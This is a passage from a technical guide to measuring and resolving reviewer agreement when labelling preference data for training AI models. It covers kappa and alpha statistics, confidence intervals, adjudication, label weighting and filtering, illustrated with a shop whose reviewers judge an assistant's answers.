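D_o is the average disagreement between labels for the same item, and D_e is the average disagreement between any two labels in the data, whichever items they belong to. For the ten drafts, D_o is 0.20. D_e is the probability that two labels drawn at random from the 30 differ, which is 2 × 23 × 7 ÷ (30 × 29) = 0.37, so alpha is 0.46. Alpha is slightly higher than Fleiss' kappa because it corrects for the small sample.

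If we add an eleventh draft that only two reviewers judged, both approving it, and a twelfth that only one judged, the twelfth is left out because its label has no other to be compared with. The eleventh is weighted by its number of labels, and including it lowers D_o to 6 ÷ 32 = 0.188 and D_e to 0.353, so alpha becomes 0.47. Alpha can also use the quadratic weights from the seven-point scale, or any other measure of distance that gives identical labels a distance of zero.

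| What the shop has | Suitable statistic |
|---|---|
| Two reviewers, labels without an order | Cohen's kappa |
| Two reviewers, an ordered scale | Weighted kappa |
| Three or more reviewers, labels without an order, the same number of judgements for every item | Fleiss' kappa |
| Two or more reviewers, with missing judgements or an ordered scale | Krippendorff's alpha |

*Counting on Consensus* (James, 2026), a guide to choosing among these measures, makes similar recommendations. But it wrongly states that alpha is equivalent to Cohen's kappa when two annotators label everything. Alpha pools the two annotators' labels, so for lenient Mina and strict Joe it is −0.06, while kappa is 0.05.

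Rare labels lower all these measures, not only Cohen's kappa. *Measuring agreement among several raters*, which proposes a further generalisation of Fleiss' kappa, advises checking the value for each category as well as the overall value.

### How precise the figure is

If Mina and Joe judged another 100 comparisons, their kappa would probably not be exactly 0.50 again. A 95% confidence interval shows how much the result could vary by chance. If they repeated the exercise many times, about 95 out of 100 intervals calculated this way would contain the true value. For their first 100 comparisons, the usual large-sample formula gives an interval of about 0.33 to 0.67.

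For the approvals it gives a range of about −0.07 to 0.65, so the shop can't tell whether Mina and Joe agree well or no better than chance. The range is this wide because they rejected only ten of the 100 drafts between them. Artstein and Poesio cite Krippendorff's rule that a sample should contain each label often enough to produce at least five agreements on it by chance. If each reviewer rejects 6% of drafts, both will reject the same draft by chance 0.36% of the time, so the shop would need nearly 1,400 drafts. It could instead learn more about the rejections by adding more faulty drafts to the sample, but the overall kappa would then describe the enriched sample rather than an ordinary week's work.

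The formula can also fail near the ends of the scale. Kowalska and colleagues got an upper limit of 1.17 for the dogs' right eyes, although kappa can't exceed 1. Bootstrapping avoids this. A computer draws 100 items at random from the original 100, returning each item before the next draw, so some appear more than once and others not at all. It calculates kappa for this sample, repeats the process thousands of times and reports the range of the middle 95% of the results.

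The computer should redraw whole groups of related items. Each pair in PairPref contains two situations with the same request, so the annotators' 400 judgements of applicability weren't independent. Lu and colleagues therefore resampled complete pairs 5,000 times and got an interval of 0.965 to 1.000. If the shop compares five pairs of answers to the same customer's question, it should keep or drop all five together. Treating them as unrelated would usually make the interval too narrow.

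An interval that excludes 0 shows only that reviewers agree more often than they would by chance, which any reviewers who can read the returns policy should do.

### Where the verbal bands and thresholds come from

Many papers describe kappa values in words, most commonly using the labels from Landis and Koch (1977), *The Measurement of Observer Agreement for Categorical Data*. They called values below 0 poor, 0 to 0.20 slight, 0.21 to 0.40 fair, 0.41 to 0.60 moderate, 0.61 to 0.80 substantial, and anything higher almost perfect.

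Landis and Koch labeled ranges of kappa to keep their wording consistent in one example, in which two neurologists sorted patients into four classes by their likelihood of having multiple sclerosis. The neurologists agreed on 43% of patients in Winnipeg and 48% in New Orleans, giving kappas of about 0.21 and 0.30. Landis and Koch call the divisions between the ranges "clearly arbitrary" and offer them as benchmarks for discussing that example. They present no evidence that data above any of these divisions are fit for a particular purpose.

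Artstein and Poesio trace the threshold of 0.8 to cut-offs that Krippendorff proposed in 1980 for content analysis, where researchers label texts and draw conclusions directly from the labels. In 1996 the computational linguist Jean Carletta passed these cut-offs on to language researchers as a general convention, in which reliability was good above 0.8 and values from 0.67 to 0.8 allowed tentative conclusions. Krippendorff had written much more cautiously about 0.67, and by 2004 he was calling even 0.8 "a pretty low standard".

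*The Hitchhiker's Guide to Agentic AI* says that values above 0.6 are generally considered acceptable and values above 0.8 strong, but gives no reason for either threshold. The 0.6 threshold probably comes from Landis and Koch, whose "substantial" band starts there.

Mina and Joe's score of 0.50 on the comparisons is therefore "moderate" by one convention and unacceptable by another. The interval around it runs from "fair" to "substantial" under the first convention. The label would also change if one answer won far more often, even if their raw agreement stayed the same.

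Artstein and Poesio found in their own projects that only values above 0.8 ensured labels of reasonable quality, and they suggest 0.8 if someone has to set a threshold. But they doubt that one threshold suits every purpose. They also describe simulations by Reidsma and Carletta, in which agreement poorly predicted how well a model learned from the labels. Noisy labels could still work if the disagreements were random, but labels with high agreement could cause trouble if the disagreements followed a pattern that the model could learn.

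*Assessing agreement using Cohen's kappa*, a statistics teaching page, gives the most sensible answer, which is that good agreement depends on what the assessment is for. The shop might start with how much harm a mistake would do. Joe rejected 4 of the 94 drafts that Mina approved. If each of those could teach the assistant a wrong returns period, 4 is too many, whatever label the kappa value gets. If Joe objected only to their tone, the shop could probably accept that many.

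### What a report of agreement should state

A reader can't reconstruct the table of reviewers' choices from kappa alone, so a report should also give the number of items and how they were chosen, the number of reviewers and whether they worked independently, and how often each reviewer used each label. Artstein and Poesio ask for the full table because a good overall figure can hide disagreement on the less common labels. The report should also give an interval for the statistic and specify exactly which one was used, with any weights, because "kappa" could mean Cohen's, Fleiss' or a weighted version.

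Whether anyone removed items before the calculation matters just as much. Suppose the shop discards ten of the 25 comparisons on which Mina and Joe disagreed, five in each direction, because it decides they were too close to be useful. Raw agreement rises from 75% to 83% and kappa from 0.50 to 0.67, although neither reviewer has changed a judgement. Discarding unclear items may be good for the training data, but the higher figures no longer describe how well reviewers agree on new work. For the same reason, the shop should calculate agreement from the original labels, before reviewers discuss their differences or someone else settles them.

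Lu and colleagues set a good example. They state that they revised 112 situations before the annotators saw them, calculated the agreement figures before any adjudication, and left five situations out of one calculation because an annotator was uncertain. They also report and explain the kappas of 0 and −0.01, when they could have reported only the 0.985.

For the approvals, the shop's report could be as short as this:

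> Mina and Joe independently checked 100 drafts, drawn at random from one week's output, against version 3 of the card. Both approved 90 and both rejected 2. Each rejected 4 that the other approved. Raw agreement was 92%, Cohen's kappa was 0.29 (95% interval −0.07 to 0.65), and agreement on rejections was 33%. We removed no drafts, and the reviewers did not discuss their decisions before we calculated agreement.

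## How often reviewers agree and how disagreements are settled

Mina and Joe agreed on 75% of their comparisons, close to the rate most published projects report. Stiennon and colleagues (2020), in *Learning to summarize from human feedback*, measured agreement while OpenAI was training models to summarise Reddit posts. Bai and colleagues measured it for Anthropic's assistant, Ouyang and colleagues for InstructGPT, and Lv and colleagues for long research reports. InstructGPT's reviewers ranked several answers at a time, while reviewers on the other projects chose the better of two texts. Two reviewers choosing between two texts at random would agree 50% of the time.

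| Project | Whose judgements | Raw agreement |
|---|---|---|
| OpenAI summaries, 2020 | Reviewers with one another | 72% |
| OpenAI summaries, 2020 | Reviewers with researchers | 77% |
| OpenAI summaries, 2020 | Researchers with one another | 73% |
| Anthropic's assistant, 2022 | Workers with researchers | about 63% |
| InstructGPT, 2022 | Reviewers who produced training data | 72.6% |
| InstructGPT, 2022 | Reviewers who produced none | 77.3% |
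| Research reports, 2026 | Experts with one another | 71.4% |

How often reviewers agree depends heavily on how different the two texts are. In the summaries project, researchers agreed about 65% of the time when both summaries came from the same model, and about 80% when a person had written one of them. Lv and colleagues deliberately made their task hard by keeping only the two best reports for each question, because a model learns little from a pair with an obvious loser.

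Surprisingly, the InstructGPT reviewers who took no screening test agreed with each other more often than those who had passed one. Ouyang and colleagues used the test to choose the training reviewers and hired the others from the same vendors. They tested for sensitivity to the preferences of different groups and skill at spotting harmful text, neither of which necessarily makes people agree. The higher agreement rate therefore doesn't show that the untested group did better work.

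Lv and colleagues had three of their 16 experts judge each of 5,651 pairs. All three agreed on 57.8% of the pairs. Fleiss' kappa was 0.428 overall, 0.503 for questions about law and 0.348 for questions about the arts. When reviewers choose two options about equally often, kappa is twice the raw agreement between two reviewers minus 1, so these figures imply raw agreement of roughly 75% for law and 67% for the arts. Taste may explain some of the gap, since legal claims are easier to check than judgements about a painting.

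Agreement rates are hard to compare between tasks that give reviewers different options. *Reward-Robust RLHF in LLMs* (2024) describes a test in which trained annotators and members of the public judged the same 209 pairs and could call a tie. The two groups gave the same verdict on 70% of the pairs and chose opposite winners on only 4.5%. On the rest, only one group called a tie. Agreement rates also depend on the number of reviewers. *Evaluating Language Models in Realistic Conversational Contexts* (2026) reports full agreement on only about 25% of items, but each item had five reviewers, so one dissenter was enough to prevent full agreement.

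Developers can raise agreement by working more closely with reviewers. *A Survey of Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2023) describes an early project in which Ziegler and colleagues had people pick the best of four texts. Researchers agreed with one another about 60% of the time, but they agreed with paid reviewers only 38% or 46% of the time, depending on the task. To address this gap, Stiennon and colleagues gave their reviewers detailed instructions, regular feedback and a shared chat room. Those reviewers agreed with researchers about as often as the researchers agreed with one another.

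Better criteria can also increase agreement. *BeaverTails* (2023), which introduces a dataset of safety judgements, reports that its researchers and annotators disagreed about topics such as gun control and about whether an incorrect answer counts as harmful. It attributes these disagreements to overly simple criteria. Revising the criteria raised agreement in quality checks by about 15%. Over two months, agreement rose from 60–70% to 88–92%.

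### What agreement implies about accuracy

The shop would like to know how often its reviewers are right, not only how often they agree. Agreement gives an estimate if each pair has one right answer, every reviewer picks it with the same probability p, and reviewers make their mistakes independently. Two reviewers then agree when both are right or both are wrong:

agreement = p² + (1 − p)²

If we treat the 72.6% in InstructGPT as agreement on pairs of answers, this gives

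p = [1 + √(2 × 0.726 − 1)] ÷ 2 = 0.836

so each reviewer is right about 84% of the time. A majority of three is right when at least two of them are:

p³ + 3p²(1 − p) = 0.928

That is about 93%. (The first equation has another solution, 16%, because reviewers who are usually wrong agree as often as reviewers who are usually right.)

These numbers are encouraging, but the assumptions behind them could be wrong without changing the 72.6%. For example, the whole team might misread the shop's card in the same way, making the wrong answer look better on 10% of pairs. Or 45% of pairs might be obvious to everyone, with reviewers only guessing on the rest.

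| What produces 72.6% agreement | One reviewer is right | A majority of three is right |
|---|---|---|
| Independent mistakes, all pairs equally hard | 84% | 93% |
| The same, but with a shared misreading on 10% of pairs | 77% | 84% |
| 45% obvious pairs, 55% guesses | 73% | 73% |

In the last case, extra reviewers add nothing, because a majority of three guesses is still a guess.

The summaries project offers a rough test of whether a majority vote removes random error. On pairs with enough labels, one reviewer agreed with the researchers 72% of the time, and the most common label of three reviewers agreed with them 77% of the time. The second figure would have been about 78% if all pairs were equally hard and reviewers made mistakes independently, whereas it would have stayed at 72% if some pairs were obvious and reviewers guessed on the rest. The result is much closer to the first case,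 so the majority vote removed a good deal of random error.

However, the test can't show that each pair had a right answer. If 83% of people simply like one summary better, the calculation is the same. The test also can't reveal a mistake that the reviewers shared with the researchers.

In practice, some pairs are also harder to judge than others. *Observational Equivalence of LLM and Human Annotation* (2026) compares 13 language models with people who labelled texts for research. In the studies with more reliable human labels, the models agreed with a person about 89% of the time on clear texts and 66% of the time on texts that divided people. People and models tend to find the same texts hard, which limits how much adding reviewers can help.

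The distinction between agreement and accuracy also affects how developers judge their models. Lv and colleagues call their 71.4% agreement rate a "practical upper bound" for any model trained on their labels, and conclude that their own model, at about 66%, had closed most of the gap. But they tested the model against majority labels, which are usually more reliable than one expert's. If the experts made independent mistakes on equally hard pairs, a perfect model would match the majority label about 92% of the time. The limit would be 71.4% only if all the disagreement came from guessing. The actual limit is probably between the two, so the model may have much more room to improve than they suggest.

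*What Users Cannot See* (2026) makes a similar point about ratings of emotional support. Averaging two experts' scores removes some of each expert's quirks, so a model can agree with the average more closely than the experts agree with each other without being a better judge than they are.

### Why reviewers disagree

In *Diverging Preferences*, Zhang, Wang and colleagues (2025) looked for the causes of disagreement in two datasets. MultiPref has four judgements for each pair of answers, and HelpSteer2, which contains Nvidia's ratings of single answers, has three to five. The researchers counted a pair as diverging if reviewers favoured different answers and at least one reviewer had more than a slight preference. They found that 39% of pairs in MultiPref and 24% in HelpSteer2 diverged.

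They then read samples of these pairs and sorted the disagreements into ten causes. A pair could have several causes, so the columns add up to more than 100%.

| Cause | MultiPref | HelpSteer2 |
|---|---|---|
| The prompt has more than one reasonable reading | 20% | 22% |
| Length and level of detail | 38% | 44% |
| Format, such as lists or headings | 20% | 32% |
| Aesthetic taste | 14% | 22% |
| Technical complexity | 10% | 10% |
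| Refusal on safety grounds | 16% | 0% |
| Refusal because of the model's limits | 4% | 4% |
| One answer complies and the other refuses | 5% | 4% |
| Both answers refuse, in different ways | 20% | 0% |
| Factual errors or broken output | 14% | 24% |

Length was the most common cause of disagreement in both datasets. In one example, a user asks whether a gold or silver necklace makes a better gift. One answer is 356 words long and the other is 53, and two careful reviewers could prefer different ones. Errors in the answers contributed to at most a quarter of the disagreements, and the researchers conclude that most disagreements reflect individual preferences rather than reviewers' mistakes.

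This is probably right for open-ended questions, but the percentages are rough. The researchers inferred the causes of disagreement from the answers, and they agreed with each other only moderately, with a Cohen's kappa of 0.59 for MultiPref and 0.58 for HelpSteer2. A reader may also attribute a disagreement to length when one reviewer had missed an error.

Each cause of disagreement needs a different response. If Joe prefers answer B because he overlooked the 14-day limit, someone should correct his label. If he and Mina read the card differently, as the two reviewers did with the one-word "No.", the card needs a clearer rule. If they differ only over warmth, which isn't on the card, the right label is a tie. A team that settles all three by vote will always get a label but won't learn that its card has a gap.

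### Votes, averages and weights

Majority vote is the simplest way to settle a disagreement, and Lv and colleagues used it for their reports. Its main drawback is that the final label doesn't show how close the vote was. If reviewers are each right 84% of the time and make independent mistakes, a unanimous label from three of them is right 99% of the time. A two-to-one label is right only 84% of the time, the same as a single reviewer's label, because two opposing votes cancel out. The shop should store the individual votes along with the final label.

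A reward model trained only on which answer won can be overconfident about pairs that divide reviewers. Zhang and colleagues trained one on HelpSteer2's combined labels to predict ratings from 1 to 5. When reviewers largely agreed on the winner, the predicted ratings of the two answers differed by 1.57 points on average. When reviewers disagreed about the winner, the difference was still 1.22, and it was 1.34 where they had strong and opposite preferences. For pairs that most reviewers called a tie, it was 0.86.

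A developer can instead give the reward model every reviewer's label as a separate example. With the basic Bradley-Terry loss, the loss for a pair with a two-to-one split is lowest at a score gap of about 0.7 (the natural logarithm of 2), whereas if the model gets only the majority label, a larger gap always lowers the loss. However, Zhang and colleagues found that even models trained on every label didn't clearly distinguish pairs that reviewers disagreed on from pairs they agreed on.

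Averaging takes into account how strongly each reviewer prefers an answer. Suppose Mina and Joe both record 1 for the headphones pair, meaning that B is slightly better, while a third reviewer, Ana, notices the false "yes" and records −3. B wins the vote by two to one, but the average is −0.33, which slightly favours A. A minority with strong preferences can therefore outweigh the majority, which helps if Ana has seen something the others missed but does harm if she gives extreme scores to everything.

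Another option is to give more weight to more accurate reviewers. The difficulty is that the shop doesn't know who is accurate until it knows the right answers. Dawid and Skene (1979), in *Maximum Likelihood Estimation of Observer Error‐Rates Using the EM Algorithm*, worked out a way to estimate both together, with medical records as their example. The method alternates between two steps:

1. Estimate the probability of each possible right answer for every item, using the reviewers' labels and their current error rates. (The first round can start from majority votes.)
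2. Re-estimate each reviewer's error rates by comparing their labels with those probabilities.

It repeats these steps until the estimates stop changing.

Suppose the method estimates that Ana is right on 95% of pairs and that Mina and Joe are each right on 70%. If Ana alone chooses A, and A and B were equally likely to be right beforehand, the odds in favour of A are

(0.95 ÷ 0.05) ÷ (0.70 ÷ 0.30)² = 19 ÷ 5.4 = 3.5

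This gives A a 78% chance of being right, although it lost the vote.

The method also estimates a separate error rate for each true label, which helps in interpreting approvals. If Joe approves 98% of good drafts and 90% of bad ones, his approval is very weak evidence that a draft is good. His rejection is stronger evidence that a draft is bad, because he rejects bad drafts five times as often as good ones.

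Weighting needs several reviewers whose work overlaps, and a record of who gave each label. With only two reviewers, a disagreement doesn't show which of them is wrong. The basic method also assumes that reviewers make independent mistakes, and it can do harm when they don't. If Mina and Joe both work from an outdated returns policy and only Ana has the current one, the method will rate Ana as unreliable and give her labels less weight. The shop can guard against this by including some items whose right answers it has already established.

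### Sending disagreements to another reviewer

With adjudication, a third reviewer judges a pair only when the first two disagree. If the third reviewer is no better than the others and judges independently, the final label is the same as it would be under a majority vote of three. At 72.6% agreement, adjudication takes an average of 2.27 judgements per pair instead of 3.

The next table compares the main options for 1,000 pairs, again on the generous assumption that reviewers make mistakes independently and are each right 84% of the time.

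| Method | Judgements needed | Pairs kept | Labels that are right |
|---|---|---|---|
| One reviewer | 1,000 | 1,000 | 84% |
| Majority of three | 3,000 | 1,000 | 93% |
| Two reviewers, then an equally good third if they disagree | 2,274 | 1,000 | 93% |
| Two reviewers, then a specialist who is right 95% of the time | 2,274 | 1,000 | 96% |
| Keep only pairs on which two reviewers agree | 2,000 | 726 | 96% |
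| Keep only pairs on which three reviewers agree | 3,000 | 589 | 99% |

A specialist adjudicator looks like good value, even though specialists cost more per judgement. But the adjudicator never sees the 27 pairs on which both reviewers made the same mistake, so the shop should also send the adjudicator a random sample of pairs on which the reviewers agreed.

Stiennon and colleagues usually collected one label per comparison because they wanted as many comparisons as possible. For the price of labeling 1,000 pairs three times each, a developer can label 3,000 pairs once, and a reward model may learn more from the larger set even though more of its labels are wrong. The case for several labels per pair is stronger when individual mistakes matter, as they do in a test set.

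Reviewers can also settle a disagreement by discussing it. In the summaries project, researchers agreed about 95% of the time on comparisons they had discussed. Discussion can reveal that someone overlooked a fact, but the 95% figure doesn't measure how reliably the researchers would judge a new pair on their own.

### How Nvidia's filter raised kappa

Nvidia combined averaging with discarding to produce HelpSteer2-Preference. Wang and colleagues began with three to five judgements for most pairs, on the scale from −3 to 3 without a zero, and processed them as follows:

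1. Keep the three judgements that are closest together.
2. Discard the pair if those three span more than two points.
3. Average the three and round to the nearest whole number.
4. Leave the pair out of training if the result is 0.

For a pair with the judgements [−3, −1, 2, 3], the closest three are −1, 2 and 3, which span four points, so the pair is discarded. The judgements [−1, −1, 1] span only two points, but their average rounds to 0, so this pair is also discarded, although a majority vote would have picked a winner.

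The second step removed 10% of pairs. Of the remainder, 22% averaged to 0 and were also dropped, leaving 7,118 pairs, about 70% of the original number. Quadratic weighted kappa was 0.489 for the raw judgements, 0.843 after the second step and 0.878 at the end. Wang and colleagues take the final figure as a sign that the data are reliable.

High agreement isn't evidence of reliable reviewers if it is measured only on pairs that were kept because the reviewers agreed. Suppose three people label 1,000 pairs by tossing coins, without reading the answers. Any two of them agree on about half the pairs, and kappa is about 0. If the dataset includes only the pairs on which all three coins match, it has about 250 pairs. On those pairs, raw agreement is 100% and kappa is 1.

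Nvidia's filter has a similar effect. The scale has no zero, so the only opposing judgements within two points of each other are −1 and 1, and the average of any three judgements that include both rounds to 0. In every pair that survives, the retained judgements therefore favour the same answer and can differ only in strength, which quadratic weights penalise lightly.

Replacing the reviewers with three dice, each numbered −3, −2, −1, 1, 2 and 3, would show how much of the final kappa the filter can produce alone.

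| Stage | Nvidia's kappa | Nvidia's pairs left | Dice: kappa | Dice: pairs left |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| All judgements | 0.489 | 100% | 0 | 100% |
| After removing wide spans | 0.843 | 90% | 0.83 | 28% |
| After removing averages of 0 | 0.878 | about 70% | 0.86 | 25% |

The raw kappa of 0.489 clearly shows that Nvidia's reviewers were not guessing, but the 0.878 does not, because the dice end up with almost the same value. The share of surviving pairs is also informative, though less so when there are more judgements to choose from. Out of five judgements, at least three always favour the same answer, and those three can never span more than two points, so the second step can't remove the pair even if the judgements are random.

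The filter did not necessarily make the data worse. When reviewers know something about the answers, the pairs they agree on are more likely to have the right label.

### What discarding contested pairs costs

Discarding contested pairs removes many wrong labels, but it also removes the hard cases. For the shop, these might include a customer who opened the box but not the sealed bag inside. A reward model trained without such pairs will still have to score answers in similar cases later.

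Gooding and Mansoor (2023), in *The Impact of Preference Agreement in Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, tested this trade-off with the OpenAI summaries. They trained four reward models on 2,000 comparisons each: those with the highest agreement, those with the lowest, a set chosen to cover the full range, and a random sample. The model trained on the full range predicted human choices best on a separate test set, and the one trained on the lowest agreement was clearly the worst.

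The models also learned to give high scores to different qualities. The next table shows how closely each model's scores matched expert ratings of news summaries, where 1 means a perfect match in ranking and 0 means no relation.

| Training set | Coherence | Factual consistency | Fluency | Relevance |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Highest agreement | 0.35 | 0.75 | 0.67 | 0.51 |
| Full range | 0.54 | 0.35 | 0.64 | 0.74 |
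| Random sample | 0.47 | 0.69 | 0.76 | 0.60 |
| Lowest agreement | −0.13 | 0.29 | 0.27 | 0.09 |

Training on clear-cut pairs gave the best match on factual consistency, perhaps because people readily agree that a summary with a false statement is worse. Training on the full range did better on coherence and relevance but much worse on factual consistency. A team that cares most about accuracy might prefer the clear-cut pairs, or a random sample, which did fairly well on everything. The sets were small, so the figures could easily change with more data.

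Stiennon and colleagues also found that filtering generally made their reward model less accurate. Low-confidence labels were less useful than confident ones, but including them was still better than leaving them out. Removing the reviewers with poorer agreement rates didn't help either. Bai and colleagues nevertheless dropped every comparison in which the reviewer chose the weakest available preference. They selected workers by how well they wrote rather than by agreement, on the theory that people who write well and hold interesting conversations also judge well.

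Together, these results support discarding pairs on which reviewers split almost evenly, since those labels are nearly random, but they don't support keeping only unanimous pairs. *Why Expert Alignment Is Hard* (2026) adds that some disagreements reflect real differences in interpretation, which both voting and discarding can erase.

Nvidia also applied its filter to the 352 pairs it set aside for validation, so accuracy on those pairs measures only how well a reward model does when reviewers agree. Reporting accuracy separately for agreed and contested pairs would avoid this problem.

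### Checking labels that a model proposes

Reviewers increasingly check labels that a model has proposed, so many disagreements are now between a person and a model. Two recent projects handled these disagreements in different ways.

Liu, Zeng and colleagues (2025), in *Skywork-Reward-V2*, started with 40 million existing preference pairs, too many for people to check. Reviewers verified a small "gold" set, and language models, given similar gold examples, labelled a larger "silver" set. The team trained a reward model on the silver labels, tested it on the gold ones, and looked for more pairs like those it got wrong. After eight rounds, software alone decided which of the remaining pairs to keep, and the final set had 26 million pairs.

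An experiment on the first round suggests that people's contribution was important. The reward model's average test score rose by 2.3 points when people filtered the new pairs, but by only 0.1 points when language models filtered them without human examples.

The resources available to the reviewers made a large difference. In another experiment, the same reviewers checked three similar batches of pairs under different conditions. The starting reward model scored 71.0.

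| What reviewers had | Score after training |
|---|---|
| Only the conversation and the two answers | 71.4 |
| Also a description of the task and guidelines for that pair | 72.1 |
| The full procedure, with search engines and other AI models | 74.2 |

Reviewers had to look up factual claims and have a model run any code, but they made the final judgement themselves. The 0.4-point gain from unaided review may be noise, since the three batches already differed by up to 0.6 points before the experiment. This is another reason for the shop to put the returns policy on the screen.

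Liu and colleagues also reused some of the pairs they had discarded. If the originally rejected answer did better in the checks, the team swapped the labels and put the pair back. Their best model's average score rose from 85.8 to 88.6 when they added these pairs. The larger amount of data may explain part of the gain, but the result shows that a mislabelled pair can still be valuable once someone corrects it.

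Huang, Zhou and colleagues (2026) instead discarded such disagreements when they built *LegalRewardBench*, a test of how well reward models judge answers to Chinese legal questions. Fixed rules or a Gemini model scored the candidate answers, and the team paired answers whose scores clearly differed. One of five law students then chose the better answer in each pair, and the team dropped the pair if the student disagreed with the automatic scores. The finished test has 1,331 pairs and took 560 hours of human checking.

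This rule removes many of the scoring model's mistakes, but it also removes cases where a person could have corrected the model. The remaining pairs are therefore probably easier for models than legal questions in general. Mistakes that the student and the model share stay in the test.

As a further check, two people judged 5% of the pairs without seeing each other's verdicts and agreed 79% of the time. Huang and colleagues don't say whether they took this sample before or after removing the disagreements. If it was after, people still disagreed on about a fifth of the sampled pairs that had passed the filter.

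Agreement between the two reviewers ranged from 65% on legal analysis to 96% on legal writing. The samples were probably tiny (11 out of 17 would give 65%). Writing tasks came with so much background material that the team showed reviewers the model's reasons for its scores, and agreement may have been high on these tasks because the same reasons persuaded both reviewers.

If the shop's reviewers judge each pair before they see the model's verdict, the shop can send every disagreement to Ana and keep the pair with the label she chooses.

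## Whether agreement shows that the labels are right

Ana's decision gives the shop one label for each disputed pair, but it doesn't show that the label is right. Agreement measures reliability, how consistently a process gives the same result. Validity is how well the results match what the process should measure. To illustrate reliability, Artstein (2012), in *Agreement as a window to the process of corpus annotation*, compares a mercury thermometer, whose readings vary by 0.1°C, with a less reliable infrared one, whose readings vary by 0.4°C. But if the mercury thermometer always reads three degrees too high, the infrared one is more accurate.

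The same can happen at the shop. Suppose the 14 days run from delivery, but the card doesn't mention this and every reviewer counts from the day of purchase. A customer who ordered headphones 16 days ago and received them 12 days ago can still return them. Mina, Joe and Ana would all prefer an answer that says no. They would agree perfectly, and the assistant would learn to turn such customers away.

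If each pair has one right answer, low agreement proves that some labels are wrong. Mina and Joe disagreed on 25 of their 100 comparisons, and one of them must be wrong each time. Together they made at least 25 mistakes, so their average accuracy can't be above 87.5%. It could be much lower, because they may both have been wrong on some of the pairs where they agreed. Artstein and Poesio say that reliability is necessary for demonstrating validity but doesn't prove it.

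### Three roles for a reviewer

Not every pair has one right answer. In *Three Models of RLHF Annotation*, Steve Coyne of the University of Toronto argues that whether a pair has one depends on which of three roles a developer wants its reviewers to play.

In the extension role, reviewers judge each case as the designers would if they had the time. The designers can overrule any label they disagree with, because its only purpose is to reflect their view.

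When labels are used as evidence, reviewers tell the designers something they don't already know, so a surprising label is a reason for the designers to think again. A label may be evidence of a fact, such as whether a dose of medicine is correct, or of what a community thinks, such as whether people find a word offensive.

In the authority role, reviewers decide how the assistant should behave. Their decision counts because of who they are, even if nobody can show that it is correct. Coyne doesn't think a lone annotator has this authority. A group can acquire it if its members are a random or representative sample of the population and the developer consents to it.

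The next table applies these roles to the headphones and to a contested moral question, where a user asks an assistant whether it is wrong to eat meat. One answer takes a side, and the other explains both sides.

| Role | Headphones | Eating meat | Is high agreement a good sign? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Extension | Which answer would the shop's manager choose? | Which answer fits the developer's policy? | Yes, if reviewers also agree with the designers |
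| Evidence of a fact | Does the policy allow this return? | Are the answer's claims about farming true? | Yes, if reviewers know the subject and judge independently |
| Evidence of opinion | How many customers would mind two extra sentences? | How many people would object to an answer that takes a side? | No, because the developer wants to know how opinion divides |
| Authority | Should the assistant ever exceed the length a customer asks for? | Should the assistant take a side? | No, because a divided vote can be as legitimate as a unanimous one |

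The shop wants its own policy applied, so it is a good sign if nine out of ten reviewers choose answer A. On the moral question, if 60% of the public want the balanced answer and 40% want the other, a panel whose members all agree is probably too uniform to represent the public. Removing members who disagree with the rest would raise kappa but make the panel less representative.

Developers often mix these roles. Coyne classifies InstructGPT as an example of extension, partly because OpenAI used 75% agreement with its researchers as a soft cut-off for choosing reviewers. But OpenAI also treated reviewers as a source of evidence when it asked applicants how well they could identify speech that different groups would find sensitive. Its instructions also didn't specify whose idea of "harmless" reviewers should use. Coyne suggests that this kind of vagueness may partly explain why agreement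 is often low.

Mixed roles can also obscure who is responsible. A company might present its reviewers as independent while selecting them for agreement with its own staff. Coyne recommends that style follow the developer's preferences, that knowledgeable reviewers check facts, and that a representative group decide how to handle political controversy. The shop's card already separates accuracy from style, so the shop could follow this advice fairly easily.

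### Whether people give the same answer twice

A label is weak evidence if the person who gave it would choose differently next week. Repeat tests measure how often people make the same choice again. *Memory-Aware Reward Modeling* reports a three-day repeat test that hid participants' earlier choices. People preferred the same answer in 51 of 75 comparisons (68.0%). The rate was 73.9% for strong preferences and 58.6% for slight ones.

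The overall rate could plausibly be anywhere from 57% to 77%, and that range is probably too narrow because only ten people took part. The difference between strong and slight preferences could be due to chance. The changes included moves to "about the same" as well as reversals. Someone who answered at random, but called a tie as often as participants usually did, would have repeated their preference about 41% of the time.

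The task also differed from the shop's. Participants chose which answer to their own ChatGPT query they would rather receive, without a rubric for what to value. How personal someone wants an answer to be may reasonably change from one day to the next, but the return period for opened headphones stays the same. Trained reviewers with a card should therefore be more consistent about accuracy, but they may be no more consistent about warmth.

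Another small test suggests that people can give fairly consistent ratings when the question is narrower. In *Revisiting LLM Homogeneity Through a Multidimensional Lens* (2026), annotators rated how similar two AI answers were on a five-point scale, then saw some pairs again much later in reverse order. They gave the same rating in 16 of 24 cases for overall similarity, 18 for form and 19 for meaning. On average, ratings changed by a third of a point or less.

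Repeat tests also help explain disagreement between reviewers. If two reviewers have the same leanings but both waver, they should agree with each other about as often as each repeats their own earlier choices. Suppose Mina and Joe each repeat 76% of their choices and match each other 75% of the time. Wavering could then account for nearly all their disagreement. If they each repeat 95% of their choices but still match each other only 75% of the time, they are probably applying different standards.

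Ghafouri, Choi and colleagues (2026), in *Position*, suggest repeating 5–8% of each reviewer's items, with at least 20 other items between the original and the repeat, and 15 to 20 repeats per person. This adds little work, but a reviewer who gives the same label on 16 of 20 repeats could have a true consistency rate from 58% to 92%, so the shop would learn more about its whole team than about any one member. The shop also shouldn't reward consistency alone, because Joe would pass the repeat test perfectly if he approved every draft without reading it.

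### Whether people notice a swapped choice

*Aligning to Illusions* (Wu, 2026) tested whether people recognise their own choices. Fifty workers from the recruitment site Prolific each compared 20 pairs of answers from Anthropic's helpfulness and harmlessness data. For half of the pairs, a follow-up page showed the chosen answer alone and asked for a reason. Four times per person, the page secretly showed the rejected answer instead, under the heading "You selected this response as the better one." Participants objected to 18 of the 200 swaps, so 91% went unnoticed.

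One participant chose an explanation of how the planet Venus became associated with Lucifer. The next page showed the other answer, which wrongly calls Lucifer a planet, and the participant praised it as "specific and accurate".

Wu argues that people partly construct their preferences while answering, so labels depend on how a developer asks. The evidence from the written reasons is more mixed. Language models sorted these reasons, and Wu reports a manual check of the results.

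| What the reason matched | Swaps | Share |
|---|---|---|
| The participant noticed the swap | 18 | 9.0% |
| The answer originally chosen | 69 | 34.5% |
| The swapped answer | 42 | 21.0% |
| Neither, because the reason was too vague | 71 | 35.5% |

Only about a fifth of the reasons clearly defended text the participant had rejected. Some people may also have noticed the swap and kept quiet, since nine who never objected during the task described it in a questionnaire afterwards.

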